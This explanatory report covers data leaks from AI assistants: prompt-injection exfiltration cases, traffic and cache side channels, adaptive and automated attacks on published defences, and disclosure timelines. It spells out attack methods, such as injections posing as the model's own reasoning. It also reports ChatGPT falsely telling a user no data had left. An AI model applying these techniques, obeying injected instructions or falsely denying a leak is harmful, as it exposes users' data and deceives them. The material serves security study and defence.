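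A repair date also doesn't always show users what was fixed. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it eight months later. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* says Microsoft made the change on its own servers and that it isn't known what the change was. By contrast, shutting down ChatGPT's shared software store clearly removed that channel.

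### Why the assistant may deny the leak

During the medical demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in secure internal storage, although the attacker's server already had the patient's name and assessment.

According to Check Point, the model assumed that the sandbox couldn't send data out. It therefore didn't treat looking up a domain name as a transfer to a third party, and ran the code without asking the user for approval. Its denial was false but consistent with the information the model had. Alternatively, the model may have given a routine reassurance without connecting the question to the code. The demonstration can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires the model to have knowingly concealed a leak.

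With EchoLeak, the model had even less evidence that data had been sent. It wrote an answer containing the address of an image. The browser then requested the image and Teams passed the request on, and neither step had to return anything to the model. If the employee had asked Copilot whether it had sent her data to anyone, it would have had no record of the transfer to check.

Even a model with a complete record would be an unreliable source about a leak, because the attacker's text is in the same context as the user's question. EchoLeak's email stopped Copilot from citing it, and Miggo's invitation made Gemini give a harmless answer. An attacker could just as easily add an instruction to deny the leak.

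Evidence has to come from records that the model doesn't write, such as network logs, and the user's company may not have the relevant ones. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it could be missing from the user's browser and the company's monitoring. CoSnitch's request looked like any other that Copilot makes to fetch a page it will summarise. If something similar happened to the finance manager, Harrow could search all its own logs without finding the request that leaked the depot plans.

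## Reading conversations from timing, packet sizes and shared caches

EchoLeak and similar attacks made an assistant send data to an outsider. An attacker can also learn about a conversation by measuring the assistant's network traffic or the speed of its replies, even when the assistant works as intended. Training the model to ignore hostile instructions does not prevent this.

Suppose Harrow's finance manager uses the staff assistant on a café's Wi-Fi. Her connection is encrypted, so someone monitoring the café's router can't read the words. But they can see when each message passes and tell how long it is, because the encryption adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to each one. Most assistants stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them, so the observer gets a long series of sizes and times for each answer, not just its total length.

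### Token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to reconstruct answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These services sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the increase in size from one message to the next gave the new token's length in characters. Lengths alone leave many possibilities, and a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways.

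The team narrowed these down by training language models on a public collection of GPT-4 answers to turn token lengths back into text. A program first split each sequence of lengths into approximate sentences at one-character tokens, which are nearly always punctuation. One model predicted the opening sentence, and a second predicted each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous prediction. Each model generated several candidates for a sentence, and the program kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

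The table shows the results for 10,000 GPT-4 answers, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical in meaning.

| Result | Opening sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5, counted as success | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

Opening sentences were easier to guess because assistants often begin with stock phrases. The threshold for success was generous. For example, a guess that alcohol harms sleep patterns counted, although the real sentence was about liver function. On traffic captured from the services, the attack succeeded on 17.7% to 53.0% of opening sentences, with the lowest rate for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

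Weiss and colleagues recommended padding each message with a random amount of meaningless text. The network company Cloudflare did this in March 2024. Later that year, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) reported that all the services had patched the flaw.

### Whisper Leak

An observer may only want to know whether someone is discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether encrypted replies reveal this, using the question of whether money laundering is legal. They sent 100 phrasings of the question 100 times each to 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of these replies, then tested them on phrasings left out of the training.

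McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by combining precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Random guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

Packet sizes alone were enough for most models, including those on OpenAI's API, so the 2024 patches probably hadn't covered every way of using these models.

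In the experiment, nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. To estimate what an internet provider could do, McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they reported 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the observer would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on a small test. If *r* is recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations wrongly flagged, then

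precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*).

For several models, the reported precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% if the classifier wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in about 2,300, so the test probably contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 5,000 could easily flag none in a test that size, but its precision at 20% recall would be only 9%.

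McDonald and Bar Or also urge caution about the projection. But their attack improved with more training data, and they didn't test longer conversations or several conversations by the same person, which could give an observer more information.

They began notifying developers in June 2025. They report that OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. The results for all 28 models predate these repairs.

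Traffic can also reveal which model someone is using. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified the model from a list of ten 97.7% of the time, and the type of request from a list of six 76.7% of the time. For teams of AI agents, they identified the type of task from a list of ten with up to 90.7% accuracy. An observer of ordinary internet traffic would probably do worse, because the researchers ran all the models on their own server and the attacker always knew the list of possible answers.

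### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, and drafting resumes from there. Predictable text therefore comes out faster than unusual text, so the pattern of fast and slow stretches depends on what the model is writing.

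Carlini and Nasr used timing to identify the topic of conversations on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. They also recovered phone and credit card numbers from prompts, but only on open-source systems and only when the attacker controlled part of the prompt. They told OpenAI about the attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April.

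Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern more reliably than timing, because several accepted tokens may travel in one packet. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) considered an eavesdropper who knows the 50 questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot. The eavesdropper records the traffic for 30 answers to each question, then matches a patient's traffic against the recordings. This method identified the question 77.6% of the time with a server more than 1,500 miles away, compared with 14.4% using timing alone. When the model chose its tokens more randomly, accuracy fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

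The eavesdropper did worse without the exact questions. In tests of three other drafting methods, rephrasing the questions cut the highest accuracy to between 18.8% and 40%. But Wei and colleagues still identified more than half the questions after padding every token to the same length, because a packet with four padded tokens is larger than a packet with one.

REST, one of the drafting methods, looks up likely continuations in a store of earlier text. The drafted tokens that the model accepts all come from the store, so a user who can see which tokens arrive together can copy parts of it. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. The simplest repair is to keep private text out of the store.

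### Shared caches

All those attacks except the last require the attacker to observe the victim's network traffic, for example from the same Wi-Fi network, a compromised router or an internet provider. The last, which exploits a shared cache, requires only an account on the same service.

A model has to process the whole request before it can answer. The calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a prompt cache can reuse them to speed up the reply to any request that begins the same way as a recent one, even if the rest differs. If customers share the cache, a fast reply to an opening the attacker has never sent suggests that someone else sent it recently.

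In principle, this lets an attacker guess a secret one piece at a time. Suppose Harrow's software starts a request with a standard form, followed by a customer's 12-digit account number, which the model reads as four tokens of three digits. The attacker knows the form and tries it with each of the 1,000 possible first tokens. The correct one matches slightly more of the stored request, so its reply comes slightly sooner. The attacker keeps that token and repeats the process for each of the other three. This takes at most 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 guesses, while guessing the whole number at once could take 1,000⁴, or 10¹².

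Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, couldn't get this to work. The speedup from one extra cached token was too small to detect reliably, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt caches the guess, so the next reply may be fast even if the guess was wrong.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three earlier attacks, including InputSnatch, reconstruct prompts with 100% success. That figure is weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against commercial services. Gu and colleagues point out that one of the three ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token on average. They acknowledge that the attack may be easier when the victim fills in a known form, as in the Harrow example.

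Gu and colleagues could detect whether a prompt's long opening was in the cache. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 commercial services with prompts of 5,000 random letters. One account sent a prompt, and another sent one that matched its first 95%. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts, collecting 250 of each.

The researchers found caching at eight services, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numbers for search software. Its GPT-4o mini chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. The researchers could learn nothing from the timing when the matching text was short.

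Gu and colleagues reported the results to the services in October 2024. They say at least five services made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or stating their policy more clearly. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out. Caches shared within an organisation can still leak information between colleagues. At Harrow, the dispatcher could test whether the finance manager had recently sent the assistant a particular long document.

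Some newer attacks target mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many components, called experts. In *MoEcho* (2025), an attacker's program on the same machine pushes all the experts out of memory, waits for the model to produce a token, then times how long each expert takes to load. The experts that load quickly are those the model has just used. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) shows that a record of which experts the model used can be enough to recover the text, but describes the work as mainly theoretical.

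### What the repairs cost

The topic-detection figures in the table are McDonald and Bar Or's scores for GPT-4o mini, on which the repairs worked unusually poorly. The question-identification figures are Wei and colleagues' results for REST, the drafting method that leaked the most.

| Repair | Effect in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic detection fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, question identification from 100% to 27% | 5 to 8 times as much data for the text itself, at the highest setting tested |
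| Padding every packet to one size | Question identification fell to chance, 2% | 230 times as much data for the text itself |
| Sending tokens in batches | Topic detection fell from 98.2% to 94.8% with batches of five, question identification from 100% to 52% when the server combined 20 rounds of drafting | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | Topic detection fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |
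| Delaying cached replies until they look uncached | Would hide cache hits; Gu and colleagues proposed it without testing it | Customers lose the faster replies, but the operator still saves computing |
| Separate caches for each customer | Customers can't detect each other's requests | The server repeats calculations that customers could have shared |

The 230-fold figure overstates the effect on total traffic because it leaves out the other data a service sends with each token. Batching worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, and they suggest sending at least five tokens at a time. They also think random padding probably makes their attack impractical, even though the score remains high.

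A defence can look stronger than it is if the attacker's classifier has never seen protected traffic. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) studied messages between AI agents and let the attacker train on the padded traffic. Padding messages to a few standard sizes used 1.5 times the bandwidth and left the attacker's score at 0.99, the same as without padding. The score fell to chance only when agents sent data at a constant rate, even with nothing to send, and kept changing their identifiers. This used much more bandwidth.

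Random delays add less overhead than sending packets at a constant rate, but they protect less. They also leave packet sizes unchanged, so they would do little against most of the attacks on streamed answers.

Separating users' caches is a more dependable repair than blurring the timing signal because it removes the signal. Gu and colleagues expect this to have little effect on performance, since different users rarely send the same long opening, but that is less true of a product that puts the same long system prompt before every user's message. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes sharing the common parts of requests but tying the private parts to the customer who sent them, so that other customers can't match them. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the cache shared until an opening is followed by suspiciously many different continuations, then makes cached and uncached replies take the same time.

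Harrow would also need to ask its developer what counts as a customer. Everyone who uses the website chat reaches the model through Harrow's account. A separate cache for Harrow would therefore keep other companies out, but it might still let one visitor test guesses about another's messages.

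## How new attacks are discovered

The researchers who audited shared caches suspected a leak and set out to measure it. Nasr and colleagues found the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT by accident. On July 11, 2023, one of them was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated a word a few times. The team didn't understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared the output with The Pile, a dataset they had used in earlier work, and found long matching sequences.

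Their paper presents the attack as a solution to the problem of getting a chat model to go back to continuing text. The odd output actually came before the explanation.

Public use hadn't exposed the flaw, although OpenAI reported a hundred million weekly ChatGPT users by November 2023. Few people have a reason to make a chatbot repeat a word hundreds of times, and most of the text that follows the repetition is nonsense. If a paragraph of it comes from an obscure web page, nobody can tell just by reading it.

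The existing tests also missed the training data ChatGPT had memorized, because they depended on the model continuing a piece of text and chat training had made ChatGPT reply instead. Testing the base model would probably have produced a different result, but only OpenAI had access to it.

### Search as a loop

Deliberate search depends less on luck. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising inputs and updates the method before the next round.

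Suppose an attacker buys access to the same assistant that Harrow's staff use and fills a practice mailbox with invented emails. He writes eight messages meant to make the assistant forward an email about a depot. The assistant ignores seven, but it responds to the eighth by searching for the depot email, then stops without forwarding it. He writes eight variations on that message and tries again.

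A useful score has to reflect partial progress. If he had counted only complete successes, all eight messages would have scored zero, and he would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

| Method | How it proposes inputs | How it scores them | How it selects and updates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculates which token changes should make the wanted output more likely | Probability of the wanted output | Keeps the best changes and recalculates | The model's weights |
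| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model writes them | A reward based on the target's behaviour | Training adjusts the attacking model | Replies, and token probabilities for some rewards |
| Evolutionary search | A model rewrites earlier attempts | A second model rates the target's response | Keeps a varied pool of the best attempts | Replies |
| People | Write and edit them | Watch what the target does | Keep what nearly worked and rethink the rest | Replies, and preferably a view of the agent's actions |

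A gradient shows how a small change to each input number would change the output. This method is hard to apply to text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the program has to switch to a real token and check whether the change helped. One well-known version uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to write a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable. An attacker without the weights can develop the attack using an open model, as PLeak did, and hope that it works on the target.

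Reinforcement learning trains a model by making it more likely to write the kind of text that has scored well. In the 2025 experiments, an attacking model had 32 sessions for each example and five tries in each session, with feedback after every try. Its early attempts against one defence, Data Sentinel, all failed. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked, then improved rapidly.

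Evolutionary search improves a pool of attack attempts without changing the attacking model. Here Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions in each round, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The program kept the best attempt within each range of length and diversity, so the pool didn't fill with near-copies.

An automated attacker optimises a score, which may not measure exactly what the researchers want. Against a defence called StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This scored highly but revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

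A developer could use the same loop to look for memorised training text. The developer would have a large advantage over outsiders at the scoring step because it can compare every output with the training set, while outsiders have to use a substitute.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers have usually tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general search program not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. None is meant to stop training data extraction, so the results are only indirect evidence about extraction.

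The team mostly reused the tests from the original papers. For jailbreaks, they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For most of the injection defences, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant handles email, chat and travel while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. StruQ and Data Sentinel had simpler tests in which the model had no tools. Because the tests differ, the success rates don't rank the defences:

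- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or reminders to the prompt. Attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against each, though not on every model.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Success rates were between 96% and 100%.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are separate filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks got past the first three about 90% of the time or more, and past PIGuard 71% of the time.
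- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The team bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. On Llama 3.3 70B, they beat MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of it, and 95% of the time once the search program had a description of how it works.

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. The table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack first, then that of evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario.

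| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

A developer who tested Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign 70B with the fixed attack would have seen it succeed 1% of the time and might have released the product. Searching for better attacks raised the success rate to 99%. A common trick was to present the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do the user's task, and reminding the model of the user's request does little to prevent this.

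On three of the four models, these two defences were no better than no defence. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, though part of the drop may be chance, since each scenario had only one run and runs vary a lot. The team still concludes that neither defence offers any improvement. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

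The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text for an AgentDojo assistant to read, watched its actions, and revised their attempts. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people because there were many of them and the program ran only once per scenario. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

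Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. This is a sensible test of a defence, but it doesn't show how much effort a criminal would need. Many models took little effort to attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half the successful searches took 14 queries or fewer.

The results don't cover defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. The team left these out because its attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

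A product can look safe because it was tested with a weak attacker. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a simple automated attacker never succeeded against current browser agents. The attacker added an ending to a standard attack, placed the result on a web page, and kept the new ending only if it raised the score, which was either 0 or 1. Every attempt scored 0, so the attacker kept no changes and could not improve. The paper warns that a stronger attacker might succeed.

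Even a strong adaptive attacker can get stuck on a few favourite techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, therefore want tests to report how many kinds of attack worked, as well as how often attacks worked. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best available attack of kind *c*. If a test tries only a set *S* of all the kinds *C*, then

min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*.

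Leaving kinds of attack out of a test can therefore only make a model look safer. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker used only text forged to look like a new turn in the conversation, the figure fell to 36%. The general attacker could presumably have used that technique, but didn't pursue it far enough.

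AutoPI, the researchers' own program, works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection. A language model writes one injection of each kind for the scenario, then revises those that fail. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AutoPI got more than 90% of the catalogue's 34 broader techniques to work at least once against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. No competing program exceeded 65%.

### Variants of known attacks

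In variant analysis, a researcher starts with a known flaw and either changes the attack until it works again or looks for the same mistake in another product. SearchLeak, for example, reused EchoLeak's trick of sending data out through a permitted Microsoft service. Researchers at Dropbox altered the repeated-word attack after OpenAI began blocking it.

A small change to an attack can make it succeed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a data-leak attack that never worked on GPT-4o in its original form but worked up to 100% of the time when recast. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that a disguised version of the repeated-word request made Gemini 2.5 Flash diverge, though the researchers did not try to extract training data.

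Some programs now automate this work. In *SIR* (2026), an attacking model chooses principles from a library, combines them into an injection, and plants it in a forum that a computer-using agent will visit. If the attack fails, the program examines the record of the agent's actions to identify what stopped it, then adds a new principle to the library for use in later attempts.

An attack that works on one model often fails on another. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) says that attack patterns learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to new targets, and its own program keeps revising a library of strategies as it runs against new tasks and models. Poor transfer makes it harder to attack many products with one message, but an attacker who can repeat the search for each product doesn't need a message that works on all of them.

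### Reviewing the whole product

Changing prompts and reading the replies can't reveal every leak. For example, someone had to examine the system around the model to find ChatGPT's domain-name channel.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security. A source is any way an attacker can influence the system. A sink is any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending a message. The reviewer lists both and looks for paths from sources to sinks.

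At Harrow, the sources would include incoming email, web pages and text that customers type into repair requests. The sinks would include sending email, loading images and adding notes to repair jobs, since customers can read those notes online. A reviewer could find the path from a hostile email to a customer's job page without writing an attack. Testing would then show how often an attack could get the model to use that path.

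The same post gives an example of why a review shouldn't stop at the input filter. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked for research on the day's emails about new employees. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the information needed to check it.

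Researchers can also find a leak without knowing where to look. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an experiment by the security firm Dragos, which sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web addresses to companies that run AI models. Each fake was unique and had no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one meant somebody had seen the prompt.

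Between July and November 2026, people tried to use fakes that Dragos had sent to at least three providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred keys to Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Dragos also found that resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts through standard logging. Some prompts meant for US providers reached Chinese AI companies.

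These are Dragos's own findings. The method gives strong evidence that a leak occurred but weaker evidence of where, because a prompt may pass through several companies. It also finds only leaks that someone exploits or accidentally reveals, so Dragos would have missed a thief who copied the prompts but never used the fakes.

### AI systems trained to attack

Developers now train models to attack their own products, a form of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The model drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then uses that record to revise the draft.

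In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them and released it to all Atlas users.

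Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report a much larger effort at OpenAI. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. In each exercise:

1. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a key, and control over one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email.
2. It tests drafts on a defending model and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't change.
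4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for ignoring it and finishing the user's task.

As the defenders learned to resist one approach, the attacker had to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. It developed more varied attacks when trained against several defenders with different weaknesses.

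One strategy that emerged is writing text that resembles the target model's own working notes. In a simulated test, GPT-Red put such text in a search result, and the target mistook it for its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out user data. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that such attacks had success rates as high as 95% or more against GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also ran GPT-Red on scenarios from an earlier public contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of that gap probably comes from practice on the target, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without practice and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people might still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In the 2025 contest, by contrast, people collectively beat the search program, but GPT-Red is a far more heavily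 trained attacker and the targets were different.

The evidence about data leaks is narrower than these figures suggest. In ten further test scenarios, with no real victim, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini, and succeeded in more of them than an untrained attacker based on GPT-5.5. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It changed a price, ordered an item and cancelled another customer's order, but didn't extract anyone's information. JustAsk got commercial models to reveal what appeared to be their hidden instructions, which is closer to a real leak, although outsiders could confirm only some of those results.

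A model that can find flaws in ordinary software might find an open database or a badly isolated sandbox, both of which have leaked conversations or could have. The GPT-Red experiments don't test this general hacking ability. In the data-theft examples that Wallace and colleagues give, the agent already has a way to send data out, and the attacker has to persuade it to do so. Cybernews reports that the thieves in the Dragos experiment had ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing computer defences, by November. This is evidence that attackers have such tools, but it doesn't show that ARTEX found the leak. Skill at breaking into servers also wouldn't show that a model could get another model to output its training text.

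### Whether automation favours attackers or defenders

Attackers need only one success, and searching for it now takes little computing time. AutoPI works through a product's normal interface and requires no training. Damianakis and Psounis put its processor time at 0.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other programs when training is included. They released it publicly so that developers could test their products, but attackers can download it too.

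A real attacker has less information than the AutoPI experiments assume. AutoPI receives the user's request and, after each attempt, a result showing whether it succeeded. Someone emailing Harrow's finance manager would know neither, and every failed email might alert her. Practising on a private copy of the assistant avoids that risk, but the copy wouldn't include her mailbox or reflect her habits.

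Developers have advantages that outsiders cannot match. OpenAI lists access to its models' weights, knowledge of its own defences and large computing resources. Its attacker, GPT-Red, which the company does not share, can also read reasoning that users never see. OpenAI can search for attacks before it releases a product and train the next model on what it finds.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the results, all reported by OpenAI, are encouraging. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on GPT-5.6, but that partly measures how well the model resists the attacker it trained against. In a harder test, which used attacks and whole types of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so nearly half still worked on the worst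 of these sets.

Training on a narrow range of attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of them built on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Automation probably favours the defender against prompt injection in a large developer's own products, at least while the developer has the stronger automated attacker and uses it before release. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. The advantage is smaller for a company like Harrow, which connects the developer's model to its own mailboxes and repair system. The developer can train the model to resist hostile emails in general, but it has never tested what happens when the assistant writes notes that Harrow's customers can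 read. Harrow could run a public attack tool on its own setup, but someone there would first have to recognise that confidential information could leak through the job notes.

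## Reporting, repair and evidence of criminal use

Suppose one of Harrow's customers reads the notes on his boiler repair online and finds a sentence about closing a depot. A hostile email may have made the assistant write it, or the assistant may have mixed up two tasks. He could tell Harrow, which connected the assistant to the job notes, or the developer, whose model wrote the sentence. He can't know which of them needs to change something.

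Longpre, Zhu and colleagues write in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of flaw.

### From report to publication

People who find a flaw usually report it privately, either to the developer or to a company that screens reports for the developer. Radware reported ZombieAgent, its email attack on ChatGPT, through one such company, Bugcrowd, on September 26, 2025. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours. Radware supplied them the next day, then sent a stronger version that it said worked every time. On September 30, Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. Four weeks later, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16.

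Flaws are harder to reproduce in a language model than in ordinary software. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a model's outputs vary with chance and context, and that differences in system prompts and tuning add to the difficulty. If a prompt produces a real address once in fifty tries on average, a developer who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing the address.

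By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days before publishing it, but the deadline is negotiable. When Dropbox reported a variant of the repeated-word attack to OpenAI, OpenAI asked for 90 days but let Dropbox publish after 55 (Breitenbach and Wood, *Bye Bye Bye*, 2024).

Developers make most of these repairs on their own servers, so every user gets them at once. But outsiders can't compare the old and new versions, as they could with installed software. They can usually only try the attack again. Breitenbach and Wood did so on January 29, 2024, and found that OpenAI now blocked their prompt.

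| Case | Reported | Developer's response | Repair | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated-word attack, ChatGPT | August 30, 2023 | Later filtered the prompts | Filter in place by January 4, 2024, at the latest | November 28, 2023, after 90 days |
| Dropbox's variant | January 24, 2024 | OpenAI confirmed it | Wider filter by January 29, after 5 days | March 19, 2024, after 55 days |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | September 26, 2025 | Bugcrowd reproduced it in 4 days | December 16, after 81 days | January 8, 2026, after 104 days |
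| Book extraction, four developers | September 9, 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report | Still worked on some systems on December 9 | After the 90-day window |

It isn't clear whether OpenAI introduced its first filter before or after the repeated-word paper came out. Breitenbach and Wood write in one place that OpenAI was filtering by then, and in another that it started afterwards. Their earliest dated example of a blocked prompt is from January 4, 2024. If the filter came afterwards, OpenAI acted only after the 90 days had passed and the attack was public.

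Four cases are too few to explain the gap between 5 days and 81. They span two years, and the reports reached developers by different routes. The dates also measure different things, since Dropbox found the new filter by testing while Radware's timeline records OpenAI's fix. One plausible explanation is that a developer can widen a filter faster than it can change how an assistant handles email and links. Book extraction would then be the hardest to repair, because the text is in the weights.

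CoSnitch doesn't fit the pattern either. It relied partly on an undocumented setting in a web link, which seems easier to remove than a memorised novel, but Microsoft took eight months to repair the flaw.

Another problem is that all these cases were published. If a finder gave up or agreed to stay silent, there are no dates to compare.

An attack may stop working for reasons other than a repair. *Extracting books from production language models* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface as of November 29, 2025. Developers routinely retire old models, so the removal may have had nothing to do with the report of the attack.

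Researchers don't always wait for a repair before publishing an attack. Check Point published its first ChatGPT flaw 38 days after OpenAI fixed it, based on dates in Infosecurity Magazine, but Adversa AI published its attack on Grok while the attack still worked. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* reports the same about the Grok attack but relays another outlet's account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

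### What developers accept as a flaw

Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Each bounty's rules determine which leaks researchers have a financial reason to look for.

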